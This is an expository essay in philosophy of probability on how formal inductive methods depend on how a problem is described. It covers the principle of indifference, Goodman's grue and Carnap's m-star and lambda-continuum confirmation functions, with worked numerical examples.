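# Representation dependence of formal inductive methods

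## What it means for an inductive method to depend on its description

Inductive reasoning goes beyond its evidence, so its conclusions can be wrong even when every observation is right. A doctor infers a disease from symptoms, and a physicist predicts the next measurement from a thousand earlier ones. A formal inductive method is a rule for making such inferences, which takes in evidence and returns a prediction or a probability. Many such rules have an awkward property called representation dependence, which means that their answers change when someone restates the same problem in different words or measures the same thing on a different scale.

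Suppose a person knows that a die has six numbered faces and will land on one of them, but knows nothing else about it, not even whether it is fair. She can list the outcomes as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Having no reason to favour any of them, she gives each an equal probability, so "six" gets 1/6. Or she can list just two outcomes, "six" and "not six". She seems to have no reason to favour either of those, so "six" now gets 1/2, even though neither the die nor her knowledge of it has changed.

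The two-way list seems silly, and Briggs defends that reaction in *Failed Counterexamples To The Principle Of Indifference* against the philosopher Paul Draper, who used the die in an unpublished paper to argue against the rule of equal shares. "Not six" is shorthand for "one or two or three or four or five", so a person who uses all her evidence will give it a probability of 5/6. Someone who knew only that "either a six comes up or it doesn't" would have a tautology, which on Briggs's view fixes no probability. This seems right for the die, but it doesn't work as a general solution because many problems have no single most detailed list of possibilities.

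### What goes in and what comes out

Before anyone can apply an inductive method, someone has to specify the possible outcomes. For one throw of a die, the usual outcome space is the set {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}, and an event such as "even" is a subset of it. A probability function assigns each event a number from 0 to 1 and assigns 1 to the whole space. If events exclude each other, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their probabilities. A prior is the probability function a person holds before seeing the evidence, such as one that gives each face 1/6. To condition on the evidence, she removes the outcomes it excludes and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they again sum to 1. In symbols, P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B). If she learns that the throw was odd, she removes 2, 4 and 6, and the probability of a 1 rises from 1/6 to (1/6)/(1/2) = 1/3.

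As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out, the axioms let people compute new probabilities from old ones but leave the initial assignment, the prior, almost entirely open. The oldest rule for choosing a prior is the principle of indifference, which gives alternatives equal probability when there is no known reason to prefer one to another. If n outcomes are mutually exclusive and cover every case, each gets probability 1/n. Laplace relied on the idea, and John Maynard Keynes named it in 1921, although he was critical of it.

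Logicians often start from a language instead of a set of outcomes. A predicate is an expression for a property, such as "is red", which holds or fails to hold of each individual. With three balls, a, b and c, and the single predicate "red", a state description specifies whether each ball is red, for example "a is red, b is red, c is not red". There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 state descriptions, and they serve as the outcomes, as the six faces did for the die. A prior distributes probability over them, and learning that a is red rules out four. Adding a second predicate, "heavy", gives 64 state descriptions for the same three balls, so the choice of vocabulary determines the outcome space.

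Some inductive methods don't use a prior. Halpern and Koller's *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* mostly studies procedures that take statements about probabilities, such as "half of all birds fly", and infer others from them. These procedures also need a space or a language to work in.

### Six kinds of re-description

Some ways of redescribing a problem may change the answer an inductive method gives, while others leave it the same. The principle of indifference is a good test case because it is so simple.

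The mildest change to a description is to rename the outcomes. If someone swaps the labels on two faces of the die, equal probabilities stay equal. Conversely, this symmetry can be used to derive equal probabilities. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, recounts E. T. Jaynes's argument that a person who is wholly ignorant about n outcomes should hold the same beliefs however their labels are shuffled, which is possible only if each outcome has probability 1/n. Swanson (2025), in *The Principles of Probability*, builds an inductive logic that also uses permutations of symbols to formulate the principle of indifference rigorously. The principle therefore reflects a real symmetry, but only among the outcomes on one particular list.

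Adding vocabulary can change the probabilities a method assigns. Suppose the person with the die also wants to know whether a certain lamp is on. If nothing connects the lamp to the die, there are now twelve outcomes, two of which are sixes, so the probability of a six is still 1/6. Now suppose that the lamp can be on only when the die lands six. This doesn't constrain the die, but it leaves only seven outcomes (one to five with the lamp off, six with it off, six with it on), and the probability of a six rises to 2/7. Halpern and Koller consider requiring a method to ignore every added statement that has no logical consequences in the old vocabulary. They show that hardly any interesting method can meet this seemingly modest requirement.

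Indifference gave conflicting probabilities for the lamp because one outcome split in two while the others stayed whole. Replacing an outcome with several finer ones is called refinement, and Norton retells a simpler example of it from Keynes. A man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, but nobody knows which. Indifference gives France a probability of 1/3, but this rises to 1/2 if Ireland and Great Britain are merged into "the British Isles". The probabilities stay consistent when every outcome splits into the same number of parts, as with the unconnected lamp. They conflict when the splitting is uneven, and ignorance does not guarantee that it will be even.

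A speaker can also redefine the basic predicates. Halpern and Koller start from the information that half of all birds fly. The predicates "bird" and "flies" allow four kinds of thing, two of them birds, so giving each kind equal probability makes the probability that a thing is a bird 1/2. The predicates "bird" and "flying bird" allow only three kinds, because every flying bird is a bird. Two of the three are birds, so the probability becomes 2/3. Half the birds fly in both versions, as the information requires. Nelson Goodman's invented colour word "grue" is the most famous redefinition of this sort.

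A continuous quantity can be described by different parameters. Norton's *Problems for Probability* compares two ways of being indifferent about where the colour of a book cover nobody has seen lies in the visible spectrum. Equal probability for equal intervals of wavelength, from 400 to 700 nanometres, gives the range from 400 to 500 a probability of 1/3. Light in that range has frequencies from 600 to 750 terahertz, and the whole visible range runs from about 430 to 750, so equal probability for equal intervals of frequency gives this light a probability of about 0.47.

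The advice to use the most detailed list cannot be applied here, because any interval of colours can be divided into smaller ones without end. Briggs answers that no real measurement is infinitely fine. If a factory makes square tiles with sides of 1, 2 or 3 inches, their areas are 1, 4 and 9 square inches, and "no more than 2 inches a side" has probability 2/3 whether one thinks in lengths or areas. That is true, but the probability now depends on whether the tile sizes go up in equal steps of length or of area. If the factory instead made tiles in steps of one square inch, from 1 to 9, four of the nine sizes would have sides of no more than 2 inches, and the probability would be 4/9.

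The last kind of re-description is a rotation of coordinates. Norton gives a discrete example in which someone has picked one square on a diamond-shaped board of 13 squares, arranged in horizontal rows of 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1. Indifference over the five rows gives each row a probability of 1/5. The top and bottom rows are single squares, both in the middle column, so that column must have a probability of at least 2/5. But a quarter turn of the board makes the columns into rows, and indifference over them gives the middle column 1/5. Neither description is more detailed or more natural, because the two look exactly alike. Rotation does not always lead to a contradiction, though. The board also has diagonal rows running in two directions, and some assignments of probability respect indifference over both.

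Rotation matters just as much to methods that assume independence, the condition that learning one quantity gives no information about another. If a point is equally likely to be anywhere in a square, its coordinates along two adjacent sides are independent, but its coordinates along the two diagonals are not, because a point at either end of one diagonal has to be at the midpoint of the other.

### When two descriptions describe the same situation

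A critic who says that a method gives two answers to one question needs a test for when two descriptions pose the same question. The usual test is whether statements in one description can be translated into the other so that one translated statement follows from another exactly when the original did. For example, "six feet tall" becomes "1.83 metres tall", "colourful" becomes "red or blue or green", and "not colourful" becomes "none of these".

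The ban on new consequences excludes translations that add information. Halpern and Koller, who turn the test into a precise condition on mappings between outcome spaces, consider a translation that renders two separate statements p and q by the same statement r. Before the translation, p could be true and q false, but afterwards this is impossible, so the translation has added the information that p and q have the same truth value. The bird example needs care for the same reason. "Flying bird" can be translated as "is a bird and flies" only once the speaker has ruled out, in the first vocabulary, the impossible case of a flying bird that isn't a bird.

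Deductive conclusions do not change when the premises are translated into another vocabulary. If all birds fly and Tweety is a bird, then Tweety flies. In a vocabulary that uses "flying bird" instead of "flies", if every bird is a flying bird and Tweety is a bird, then Tweety is a flying bird. A conclusion follows deductively when every outcome that makes the premises true also makes the conclusion true. A good translation preserves these relations of inclusion, but it need not preserve the number of outcomes or the lengths of intervals. The principle of indifference assigns probabilities by counting outcomes and measuring intervals, so its conclusions can change under such a translation.

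Deduction is stable under changes of description because it concludes very little. The fact that a die has six faces implies only that the probability of rolling a six is between 0 and 1. Getting a definite number requires an assumption that logic does not supply.

The test is also liberal enough to allow a translation that turns "red" into "sparrow", as long as the translation preserves logical relations. Halpern and Koller see no reason why a method should give the same answers after such a change, which suggests that preserving logical relations may not be enough to make two descriptions equivalent for induction.

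### An error, or information?

One response to the examples is that they reveal a flaw. Terrence Fine, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argued in 1973 that a person who is truly ignorant about some alternatives is just as ignorant about their combinations and subdivisions, yet the principle of indifference gives different probabilities depending on which of these she considers.

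Norton accepts that these problems arise but blames a different assumption. He thinks it is close to a platitude that people with no reason to prefer an outcome should not prefer it, and that the mistake is to insist that complete ignorance must be a probability distribution. In his alternative, every outcome that is neither certain nor impossible gets the same ignorance value, and so does every combination of such outcomes that is itself neither certain nor impossible. For a die roll, "six", "not six" and "even" all get the same value. These values do not change when the outcomes are divided more finely, but they are not additive and cannot rank "six" below "one to five". Eva, in *Principles of Indifference*, also tries to rescue the principle without starting from numerical degrees of belief, using judgements of being more confident of one thing than of another.

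The rival response is that the description already carried information, and physics provides an example. Suppose two particles can each be in one of two states, and we want the probability that both are in the same one. If the particles count as distinct, there are four equally probable arrangements and the answer is 1/2. If only the number in each state counts, there are three and the answer is 2/3. If no two particles can share a state, there is only one and the answer is 0. These are the smallest cases of Maxwell–Boltzmann, Bose–Einstein and Fermi–Dirac statistics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that photons obey Bose–Einstein statistics and electrons Fermi–Dirac, that no known particles obey Maxwell–Boltzmann, and that nobody could have worked this out in advance. Each kind of particle had a correct list of equally probable cases, but physicists needed experiments to find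 it.

Norton gives a similar example with two coins on display. The probability that they show one head and one tail depends on how they were placed. If a collector laid them out so that visitors can see both sides, it is close to 1. Anyone who has done probability exercises will say 1/2, as for two fair tosses, but that answer treats the four possible arrangements as equally likely, which is a guess about how the coins got there.

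Halpern and Koller have a good deal of sympathy with the view that vocabulary is information. A person who chooses a vocabulary builds in a bias about the world, and machine learning researchers have long accepted that nothing learns from evidence without some bias. But suppose one agent has sensors for temperature and motion, and another has sensors for colour and distance. Neither has observed anything yet, and both can talk about how far away a certain tree is. If vocabulary is information, they may reasonably disagree about the distance, and they should swap opinions if they swap sensors, even before observing the tree. Halpern and Koller find this hard to accept, and place the right answer somewhere between requiring invariance under every translation and requiring no invariance at all.

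The physicists could cite experiments to support their choice of which cases to treat as equally probable, but the two agents and the person with the die have no such experiments to cite. If a method's answer changes with the description, is the method wrong, or does the description carry information? If it does, how did that information get there?

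## Goodman's grue and the choice of predicates

In the 1940s the philosopher Carl Hempel wanted a definition of confirmation that depended only on the form of sentences, as logicians already had for proof. His guiding idea was that a generalisation gains support from its instances. A black raven confirms "All ravens are black", and a green emerald confirms "All emeralds are green" in the same way.

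Goodman invented "grue" to show that logical form alone does not determine whether evidence confirms a hypothesis. His first example, in 1946, used marbles drawn from an urn, and in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) he used emeralds instead.

### The same emeralds, two predictions

Goodman defines "grue" relative to a future time t, such as the end of 2030. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before t, or if it is blue and no one does. A thing is "bleen" if it is blue and someone examines it before t, or if it is green and no one does.

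| | Examined before t | Not examined before t |
|---|---|---|
| Green | grue | bleen |
| Blue | bleen | grue |

Suppose jewellers examined a thousand emeralds before t and found every one green. By the definition, each is also grue, so each is an instance of both "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue". The two sentences have the same form, so on Hempel's idea the thousand stones confirm both. But an emerald that nobody examines until 2031 is green if all emeralds are green, and blue if all emeralds are grue. The same evidence supports two generalisations that conflict about every emerald not examined before t.

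If we replace "blue" with "red" or "transparent", the same stones confirm that later emeralds will be red or transparent. Neth's *Random Emeralds* quotes Goodman's summary that "regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere".

Goodman's definition does not require an emerald to change colour. A grue emerald first examined in 2031 was blue all along. Some later writers, including Sober in *No Model, No Inference*, drop the condition about examination and define "grue" by time alone. Under that definition, a stone that stays grue has to turn from green to blue, which makes the hypothesis sound stranger than Goodman's original.

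Goodman called a predicate projectible if its observed instances support the prediction of further instances. His "new riddle of induction" is the problem of saying which predicates are projectible, and why. Ordinary predicates can also fail to be projectible. Learning that one piece of copper conducts electricity makes it more credible that other pieces do, but learning that one man in a room is a third son does not make it more credible that the other men there are.

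### Which word mentions the time?

The obvious objection to "grue" is that its definition mentions a date, while that of "green" does not. Rudolf Carnap developed this objection carefully in 1947. He distinguished purely qualitative properties, such as being blue, which can be defined without mentioning any particular individual or position, from purely positional ones, such as being identical with a certain object, which can be defined by such mentions alone. Mixed properties combine qualitative and positional elements. Carnap tentatively suggested that all purely qualitative properties are projectible, that no purely positional ones are, and that the mixed ones need more study. "Grue" is mixed, since its definition combines colours with a particular time.

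Goodman replied that "green" and "blue" can equally be defined in terms of "grue" and "bleen". People who learned "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would have to define a thing as green if it is examined before t and is grue, or is not examined before t and is bleen. They would define "blue" similarly. In their language, the definitions of "green" and "blue" mention a date, while "grue" and "bleen" are purely qualitative. Every statement about green, blue and t has an exact equivalent about grue, bleen and t, and the translation preserves all the logical relations between statements. A rule that depends only on logical form must therefore treat the two vocabularies alike.

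Carnap had required the basic predicates of his language to stand for simple qualities, which cannot be analyzed further. If green is simple and grue is not, the symmetry between them fails. But this reply works only if simplicity does not depend on the language one starts from, and the translation provides no evidence of that.

Richard Swinburne looked instead at how people apply the words. Someone can tell that a stone is green without knowing the date, but needs the date to tell whether it is grue, and redefining "green" doesn't change that. This seems to be a real difference between the predicates, at least for people with eyes like ours. It is much less clear why it should bear on the colour of stones nobody has seen.

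### Habit, similarity and nature

Goodman thought the difference lay in the history of the words. People have made many predictions and generalisations using "green" and none using "grue". He called this record of use entrenchment. When two generalisations fit the evidence but conflict, his rule was to choose the one whose predicate is better entrenched. He saw no need for a deeper justification, because he thought that rules of deduction are also justified by fitting the inferences people accept. Goodman (1984) still held that a valid induction needs "right categorization" as well as the right formal relations between sentences. On this view, a system of categories is neither true nor false, but an induction that uses the wrong categories is invalid even if its conclusion is true.

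Sober does not see why people's use of a word should be evidence about emeralds. Entrenchment is a fact about the past, and he argues that a description of the past cannot by itself favour one prediction over another. If Goodman was only describing how people reason, Sober doubts the description as well. Brian Skyrms is more sympathetic. He thinks a good theory would base present judgements of projectibility on earlier ones and on how the earlier predictions turned out, and he regards this circularity as harmless. But past success does not distinguish "green" from "grue", because anyone who correctly predicted a green emerald before t would have been equally correct in predicting a grue one. Only the record of use favours "green", and Sober questions whether that record is relevant.

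W. V. Quine traced projectibility to similarity. Two green emeralds seem more alike than two grue emeralds of which only one is green, so green things form a natural kind and grue things do not. He also pointed out that the negation of a projectible predicate may not be projectible. A green leaf is an instance of "All non-black things are non-ravens", which is logically equivalent to "All ravens are black", yet the leaf does not seem to support the claim about ravens. Quine's explanation was that "non-black" and "non-raven" are not projectible, although "black" and "raven" are.

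Quine could not define kinds in terms of similarity, or define similarity in logical terms. He thought people are born with a sense of similarity, and he suggested that natural selection had favoured the sense that led to successful predictions. This plausibly explains why people project "green", but it doesn't justify the practice, because creatures that sorted stones by grueness would have made the same predictions as people about stones seen up to t, and selection could not have eliminated them.

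Lewis's *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) places the difference between green and grue in the world instead of in human psychology. Lewis held that every set of actual and possible objects, however miscellaneous, has a matching property, which is membership of the set, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction* explains. On this view, grue is as much a property as green, but some properties are more natural than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* lists green and grue as one of several contrasting pairs. Another is "being electrically charged" and "being electrically charged and not part of a fish".

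Many people will agree that the fish makes the property less natural. But Lewis's proposal doesn't explain why predictions about natural properties are more probable. And if the world does have a privileged list of properties, nobody can check that green is on it by looking at emeralds before t. Lewis wrote that a charitable interpreter will credit people with a bias towards believing that things are green rather than grue. This is guidance on which beliefs to attribute to people, and it leaves open whether the bias is a good one.

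The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors tried to make Quine's idea of similarity precise by treating it as distance. In what he calls a conceptual space, each dimension is a quality such as hue or brightness, each object is a point, and similar objects lie close together. A property is a region of the space, and Gärdenfors counts it as natural only if the region is convex, meaning that everything between any two points in the region also lies inside it.

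Grue can be tested for convexity on a plot of each stone's hue against the time when someone first examines it. "Green" is a straight band across the plot, so it is convex. "Grue" is a band that jumps from green to blue at t. A straight line from a green stone first examined the day before t to a blue stone first examined a year later connects two grue stones. Soon after t, the line still passes through green hues, which are no longer grue, so the region is not convex.

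But convexity depends on the coordinates. If we replace hue with a quantity that agrees with it until t and afterwards swaps the greens with the blues, "grue" becomes the straight band and "green" the one that jumps. Gärdenfors can exclude the new coordinate because he takes his dimensions from psychological data, such as people's judgements of which colours look alike. That brings back the question Quine faced. Scholz (2023), in *Conceptual Spaces*, presses it by arguing that the larger concern behind the riddle is what justifies our inferences, and a map of human similarity judgements doesn't obviously justify them. Whether natural concepts have to be convex is also disputed within the theory, and Hernández Conde, in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, denies that they do.

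### How the sample came about

In 1975 Frank Jackson proposed looking at how people got their evidence. An emerald that someone has examined and found green would still have been green if nobody had examined it. But it would not have been grue, because an unexamined green stone is bleen. Examining the stones therefore made them grue, so a sample of examined stones is a poor guide to whether the unexamined ones are grue. Jackson's rule is to project a predicate only if the observed things would still have satisfied it had nobody observed them.

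This idea is attractive because it treats grue as a case of a problem scientists already worry about. If every fish in a catch is longer than ten centimetres because the net lets smaller ones through, nobody should conclude that all the fish in the lake are that long.

Warren (2021), in *Gruesome Counterfactuals*, discusses the objection that people who project "grue" could make counterfactual judgements that match ours. They would judge that an examined emerald would still have been grue if nobody had examined it, and so would have been blue. To call them wrong, we have to say which features of a stone stay fixed when we imagine that nobody looked at it, and they hold grueness fixed where we hold colour fixed. Some defenders of the counterfactual approach accept this symmetry and argue for a weaker conclusion. Alfred Schramm, for instance, tries to show only that the evidence confirms at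 most one of the two generalisations.

### Equal likelihoods

Bayes's theorem shows exactly where a difference between the hypotheses has to come from. Write E for the evidence that every emerald examined so far is green. The probability that a hypothesis gives to the evidence is its likelihood. The theorem implies that

P(all green | E) / P(all grue | E) = [P(E | all green) / P(E | all grue)] × [P(all green) / P(all grue)].

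Both hypotheses entail that emeralds examined before t are green, so both likelihoods are 1 and the first ratio on the right is 1. The ratio of the two hypotheses' probabilities therefore keeps its initial value, however many emeralds people examine before t.

Suppose there are four emeralds, each green or blue, and that t falls after the second is observed. Neth gives equal probability to each possible number of green stones, from none to four, and divides it equally among the orderings. "All green" is the only ordering with four green stones, so it gets 1/5. "All grue" means green, green, blue, blue, which is one of six orderings with two green stones, so it gets 1/30. The probability that the first two are green is 1/3, so conditioning on this triples the probabilities of both hypotheses, to 3/5 and 1/10. Someone who instead starts with equal probability for each possible number of grue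 stones gets the same values with the hypotheses swapped.

| Starting point | Stage | All green | All grue | Third emerald green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares by number of green stones | Before | 1/5 | 1/30 | 1/2 |
| | After two green | 3/5 | 1/10 | 3/4 |
| Equal shares by number of grue stones | Before | 1/30 | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| | After two green | 1/10 | 3/5 | 1/4 |

The evidence confirms both hypotheses in both cases, and the odds stay at six to one. The two people see the same stones and use the same theorem, but they form opposite expectations about the third stone because they apply the principle of indifference to different predicates.

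Neutrality between the vocabularies does not solve the problem. Neth (2026), in *Gruesome predictions*, considers two emeralds and gives each of the four colour sequences a probability of 1/4. This prior treats green and grue alike, but after a green first stone, the probability of a green second stone is still 1/2. A general proof in pure inductive logic shows that a probability function with this symmetry projects neither predicate.

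Raising the probability of a generalisation is also different from raising the probability of its next instance. Sober shows this with an urn filled with a thousand balls, each drawn at random from a source that is half red and half green. If 250 balls are drawn from the urn without replacement and all are green, the probability that all thousand were green rises from 1/2^1000 to 1/2^750, but the next ball is still as likely to be red as green. (Sober puts each ball back and still gives 1/2, but the probability of green should then be about 0.6, because the next ball may be one already seen.) The example also counts against Goodman's link between confirmation and laws, because the generalisation gains support from its instances even though it would be a fluke if true.

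Sober concludes that people who expect green emeralds rely on a theory about the world. They may assume, for example, that emeralds share a physical structure that determines their colour. Without some such assumption, he says, nothing favours green over grue. He rejects simplicity as a substitute because he thinks a simpler hypothesis is more probable only when some fact about the subject makes it so. Measuring simplicity by program length would in any case require choosing a programming language.

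### A reason for the prior

Neth agrees that the difference must lie in the prior, and gives a reason that doesn't depend on which words are basic. Suppose someone examines emeralds in a random order, and whether stones are green is probabilistically independent of when they turn up. Then every ordering of a given number of green and blue stones must have the same probability, a condition called exchangeability. If there will be ten emeralds and t falls after the fifth, "all grue" is one of 252 orderings of five green and five blue stones, so its probability is at most 1/252. With fifty emeralds and t still after the fifth, the limit is 1 in 2,118,760. Exchangeability sets no such limit on "all green".

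This doesn't guarantee that "all green" has a higher prior probability than "all grue". But with ten emeralds, a person could give "all grue" the higher prior only if they thought exactly five green stones more than 252 times as probable as ten.

A grue speaker can try the same argument, requiring every ordering of a given number of grue and bleen stones to be equally probable. Neth replies that random sampling does not support this requirement. If two emeralds are examined, one before t and one after, "grue then bleen" means that both are green and "bleen then grue" means that both are blue, so the requirement would make these outcomes equally probable. But a person sampling at random might well give probability 0.6 to two blue stones and 0.4 to two green ones. If she then learned that a particular stone was grue, she would think it more likely than not that it would turn up second, whereas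 learning that it was green would give her no information about the order.

The person in the table who began by giving equal probability to each number of grue emeralds also violates Neth's conditions. If told that two of the four emeralds are green and two are blue, she would give probability 3/8 to the two green ones coming first. That probability should be 1/6 if the sampling is random and the colours are independent of the order.

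A grue speaker could insist that being grue, and not being green, is independent of when an emerald is found. Neth allows that this is consistent, but points out that it is a claim about emeralds, which speaking the grue language does not commit anyone to. Two people can share a vocabulary and disagree about the claim, or use different vocabularies and agree. This seems to me the most promising of the replies, because it replaces a dispute about words with one about which things are independent of which.

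It has limits. An exchangeable prior ignores order, so after a long run of green, blue, green, blue it may assign a probability of about 1/2 to the next stone being green, although most people would have spotted the pattern. Neth also doesn't explain what grounds the belief that colour is independent of observation, and suggests that it may have no objective ground.

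## Carnap's confirmation functions

Carnap hoped that logic could supply the prior, which Neth leaves to a belief about emeralds. In *On Inductive Logic* (1945), he defined a "degree of confirmation" c(h, e), which measures how strongly evidence e supports hypothesis h. He thought of it as partial entailment. If c(h, e) = 3/4, then h is true in three quarters of the state descriptions in which e is true, as weighted by some measure.

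On this view "c(h, e) = 3/4" is a truth of logic. People need observation to find out whether e is true, but not to work out how far e supports h. Carnap distinguished this notion from the other sense of probability, how often something happens in the long run.

However, the logical truth holds only within a language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that Carnap treated rules of induction, like rules of deduction, as part of a linguistic framework. He wrote in 1950 that degree of confirmation is relative to the evidence and, "like all semantical concepts", to the "language system".

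Carnap chooses a prior, m, that gives every state description a positive weight, and calculates the degree of confirmation, c(h, e), by conditioning m on e. The value of c(h, e) therefore depends on the choice of weights.

### Two ways to share the weight equally

With three individuals, a, b and c, and one predicate, F, there are eight state descriptions. The obvious choice of function, usually called m-dagger, gives each a weight of 1/8. If a and b are both F, two state descriptions remain, one in which c is F and one in which it isn't. They have equal weights, so the probability that c is F is 1/2. It would also be 1/2 if neither a nor b were F, and Carnap shows that the same happens with a hundred observed individuals, so someone who used m-dagger would never learn from experience. Carnap thought Wittgenstein had defined probability this way in the *Tractatus* without examining the consequences.

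Carnap's own proposal, m-star, starts from structure descriptions, which state how many individuals there are of each kind but not which ones they are. Here there are four structure descriptions, because the number of Fs can be three, two, one or none. M-star gives each a probability of 1/4 and divides it equally among the corresponding state descriptions.

| Number of Fs | State descriptions | m-dagger, each | m-star, each |
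|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

If a and b are F, two state descriptions remain, with weights of 1/4 and 1/12. The probability that c is F is therefore (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4, up from 1/2 before any observation and 2/3 after the first F. The probability rises because m-star is, in effect, biased towards uniform worlds. It assigns 1/4 to the single arrangement in which all three are F, but divides 1/4 equally among the three arrangements with exactly two Fs.

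Carnap was confident that logic should treat all individuals alike, so he required the exchangeability that Neth also uses. He was much less confident about the other half of this definition, which gives equal weights to structure descriptions. He had rejected the principle of indifference because it leads to contradictions, and he thought structure descriptions were too unlike one another for it to apply anyway. He said that only the consequences of m-star could justify it.

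### Adding an unrelated predicate

One awkward consequence is that if ten individuals have been observed and all are F, the probability that the eleventh is F is 11/12. With eleven individuals and one predicate, there are twelve structure descriptions, each with a weight of 1/12. "All eleven are F" is a single arrangement, so it has the full 1/12. "The first ten are F and the eleventh is not" is one of eleven arrangements with ten Fs, so it has 1/132. The odds that the eleventh is F are therefore 11 to 1.

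Adding a predicate G that is unrelated to F gives four atoms: F and G, F without G, G without F, and neither. If n individuals are distributed over k atoms, with n_i of them in atom i, there are n!/(n_1! ⋯ n_k!) ways to arrange them with those counts. If the next individual falls in atom i, the factorial for that atom grows by a factor of n_i + 1. Fewer arrangements then share the weight, so each gets a weight proportional to n_i + 1. These numbers add up to n + k over all the atoms, so the probability that the next individual falls in atom i is (n_i + 1)/(n + k).

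F covers two of the four atoms. If x of the ten Fs are also G, the probability that the eleventh is F is

(x + 1)/14 + (10 − x + 1)/14 = 12/14.

The x cancels out, so the result is the same no matter how many of the ten are G, even for someone who never checked. The probability of another F has fallen from about 0.92 to 0.86, although nobody has learned anything about F.

Adding more predicates lowers the probability further. With q predicates there are 2^q atoms, half of which include F, and the probability is (10 + 2^(q−1))/(10 + 2^q). With ten predicates it is about 0.505. If the vocabulary is large enough, m-star gives almost the same probability as m-dagger.

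The effect on generalisations is larger. If there are twenty individuals and the first ten are F, Carnap's formulas give "all twenty are F" a probability of 11/21, or 0.52, in the language with one predicate and 0.31 in the language with two. In an infinite population both probabilities fall to zero. Carnap did not find this alarming. He pointed out that an engineer who calls a law reliable is betting only that this bridge won't be a counterexample, not that the law holds for every instance in the universe.

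Carnap had a good reason to make his confirmation functions depend on the number of atoms. Under Laplace's rule of succession, if s_1 of s observed things have a property, the next has it with probability (s_1 + 1)/(s + 2). For a die nobody has thrown, this gives each of the six faces a probability of 1/2. Carnap corrected this by taking into account a property's width, the number of atoms it covers. If there are k atoms in all, a property of width w has a starting probability of w/k, which is 1/6 for each face of the die. After s observations, the probability is (s_1 + w)/(s + k).

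In the example with G, F starts at probability 1/2 in both languages, because it covers one atom of two in the first and two of four in the second. But the extra predicate still causes a problem, because in m-star the number k also determines how much evidence it takes to move a person away from that starting point.

### The lambda-continuum

In *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1952), Carnap gave the second job to a separate number, λ (lambda). From a few axioms he obtained a whole range of methods, in which the probability that the next individual falls in atom i is

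(n_i + λ/k)/(n + λ).

The formula works as if λ imaginary observations, spread evenly over the atoms, had been added to the n real ones. When λ = k, each atom gets one imaginary observation and the formula is that of m-star. As λ grows without limit, the real observations count for less and less, and the probability approaches 1/k, the value under m-dagger. Setting λ = 0 gives the "straight rule", which equates the probability with the observed frequency n_i/n. Carnap found this rule hardly acceptable, because observing three Fs out of three would make the next F certain.

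If λ stays fixed when the vocabulary grows, the effect of the unrelated predicate disappears. This is because a new yes-or-no predicate splits every atom in two, one part with the new property and one without it, as Kließ and Paris (2018) spell out in *Predicate Exchangeability and Language Invariance in Pure Inductive Logic*. F therefore always covers half of the k atoms, and its share of the imaginary observations is (k/2) × (λ/k) = λ/2. After ten Fs, the probability of another is (10 + λ/2)/(10 + λ), which does not depend on k.

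| Predicates | Atoms | Next F, m-star | Next F, λ fixed at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.917 | 0.917 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.857 | 0.917 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.778 | 0.917 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.505 | 0.917 |

In these terms, a person who always uses m-star doubles λ every time she learns a new predicate. This makes her more cautious, and it is hard to see why learning a predicate should do that.

Someone still has to choose λ, and the choice affects the predictions. After the same ten Fs, the probability of another is 0.92 if λ is 2, 0.75 if it is 10 and 0.55 if it is 100. Fine's *Logical (Conditional) Probability* suggests reading a small λ as an expectation that some kinds of individual will be much more common than others, and a large one as an expectation of balance. Either expectation is an opinion about the world, which a purely logical theory was supposed to avoid. Carnap offered several arguments for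 particular values, but they led to different ones. In 1952 he compared an inductive method to a saw or a car, which its owner replaces when a better one comes along. He later moved back towards choosing on principle.

Fixing λ also protects only predictions about individuals of whom nothing else is known. Suppose that the ten observed individuals were all both F and G, and that the next one is known to lack G. It must belong to one of two atoms, "F without G" or "neither F nor G", and none of the observed individuals belongs to either. The two atoms are therefore equally probable, and the probability of F is 1/2 for any positive λ. If F is "green" and G is "examined before t", then a thousand green emeralds examined before t provide no guidance about the color of the first one examined later. A person who uses these methods learns about each atom separately and ignores the fact that "F and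 G" resembles "F without G" more than it resembles "neither F nor G".

### A complete list of qualities

Carnap first responded to the dependence, in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), by restricting the language. He required the basic predicates to be complete, meaning that together they could express every qualitative attribute of the individuals. If a language meets this requirement, no unrelated G is left to add, and k has one correct value.

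Gärdenfors (1992) notes in *Three Levels of Inductive Inference* that Carnap also required the basic predicates to be logically independent. The review *Carnap's Foundation of Probability Theory* gives "warm" and "warmer" as a pair that fails this test. The requirement matters because m-star counts combinations of predicates, and with a pair such as "bird" and "flying bird", one combination is impossible: something that is a flying bird but not a bird.

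But logic does not determine which qualities are basic or when the list is complete. Gärdenfors objects that much of the inductive work is already done once someone has a set of basic predicates. His example is Newton's distinction between weight and mass, which people had to discover and which has no counterpart in ordinary perception. A physicist before Newton could not have known that her list lacked an entry, so if confirmation is relative to the complete list, she could not have calculated it correctly.

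Requiring a complete list of predicates also creates a problem for m-star. Such a list would presumably be long, and even twenty yes-or-no predicates give 1,048,576 atoms. With that many atoms, observing a thousand Fs in a row would raise the probability that the next individual is F from 0.5 to only about 0.5005, if nothing else were known about that individual. The requirement does give the question a single answer, but the answer is close to that of m-dagger, which Carnap had rejected because it doesn't allow learning from experience.

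Fine describes languages whose predicates come in families, such as a set of colours where each individual has exactly one colour. Carnap suggested in his later axioms that adding a new family should leave existing degrees of confirmation unchanged. The formula with a fixed λ meets this condition because a new family splits every atom into the same number of parts.

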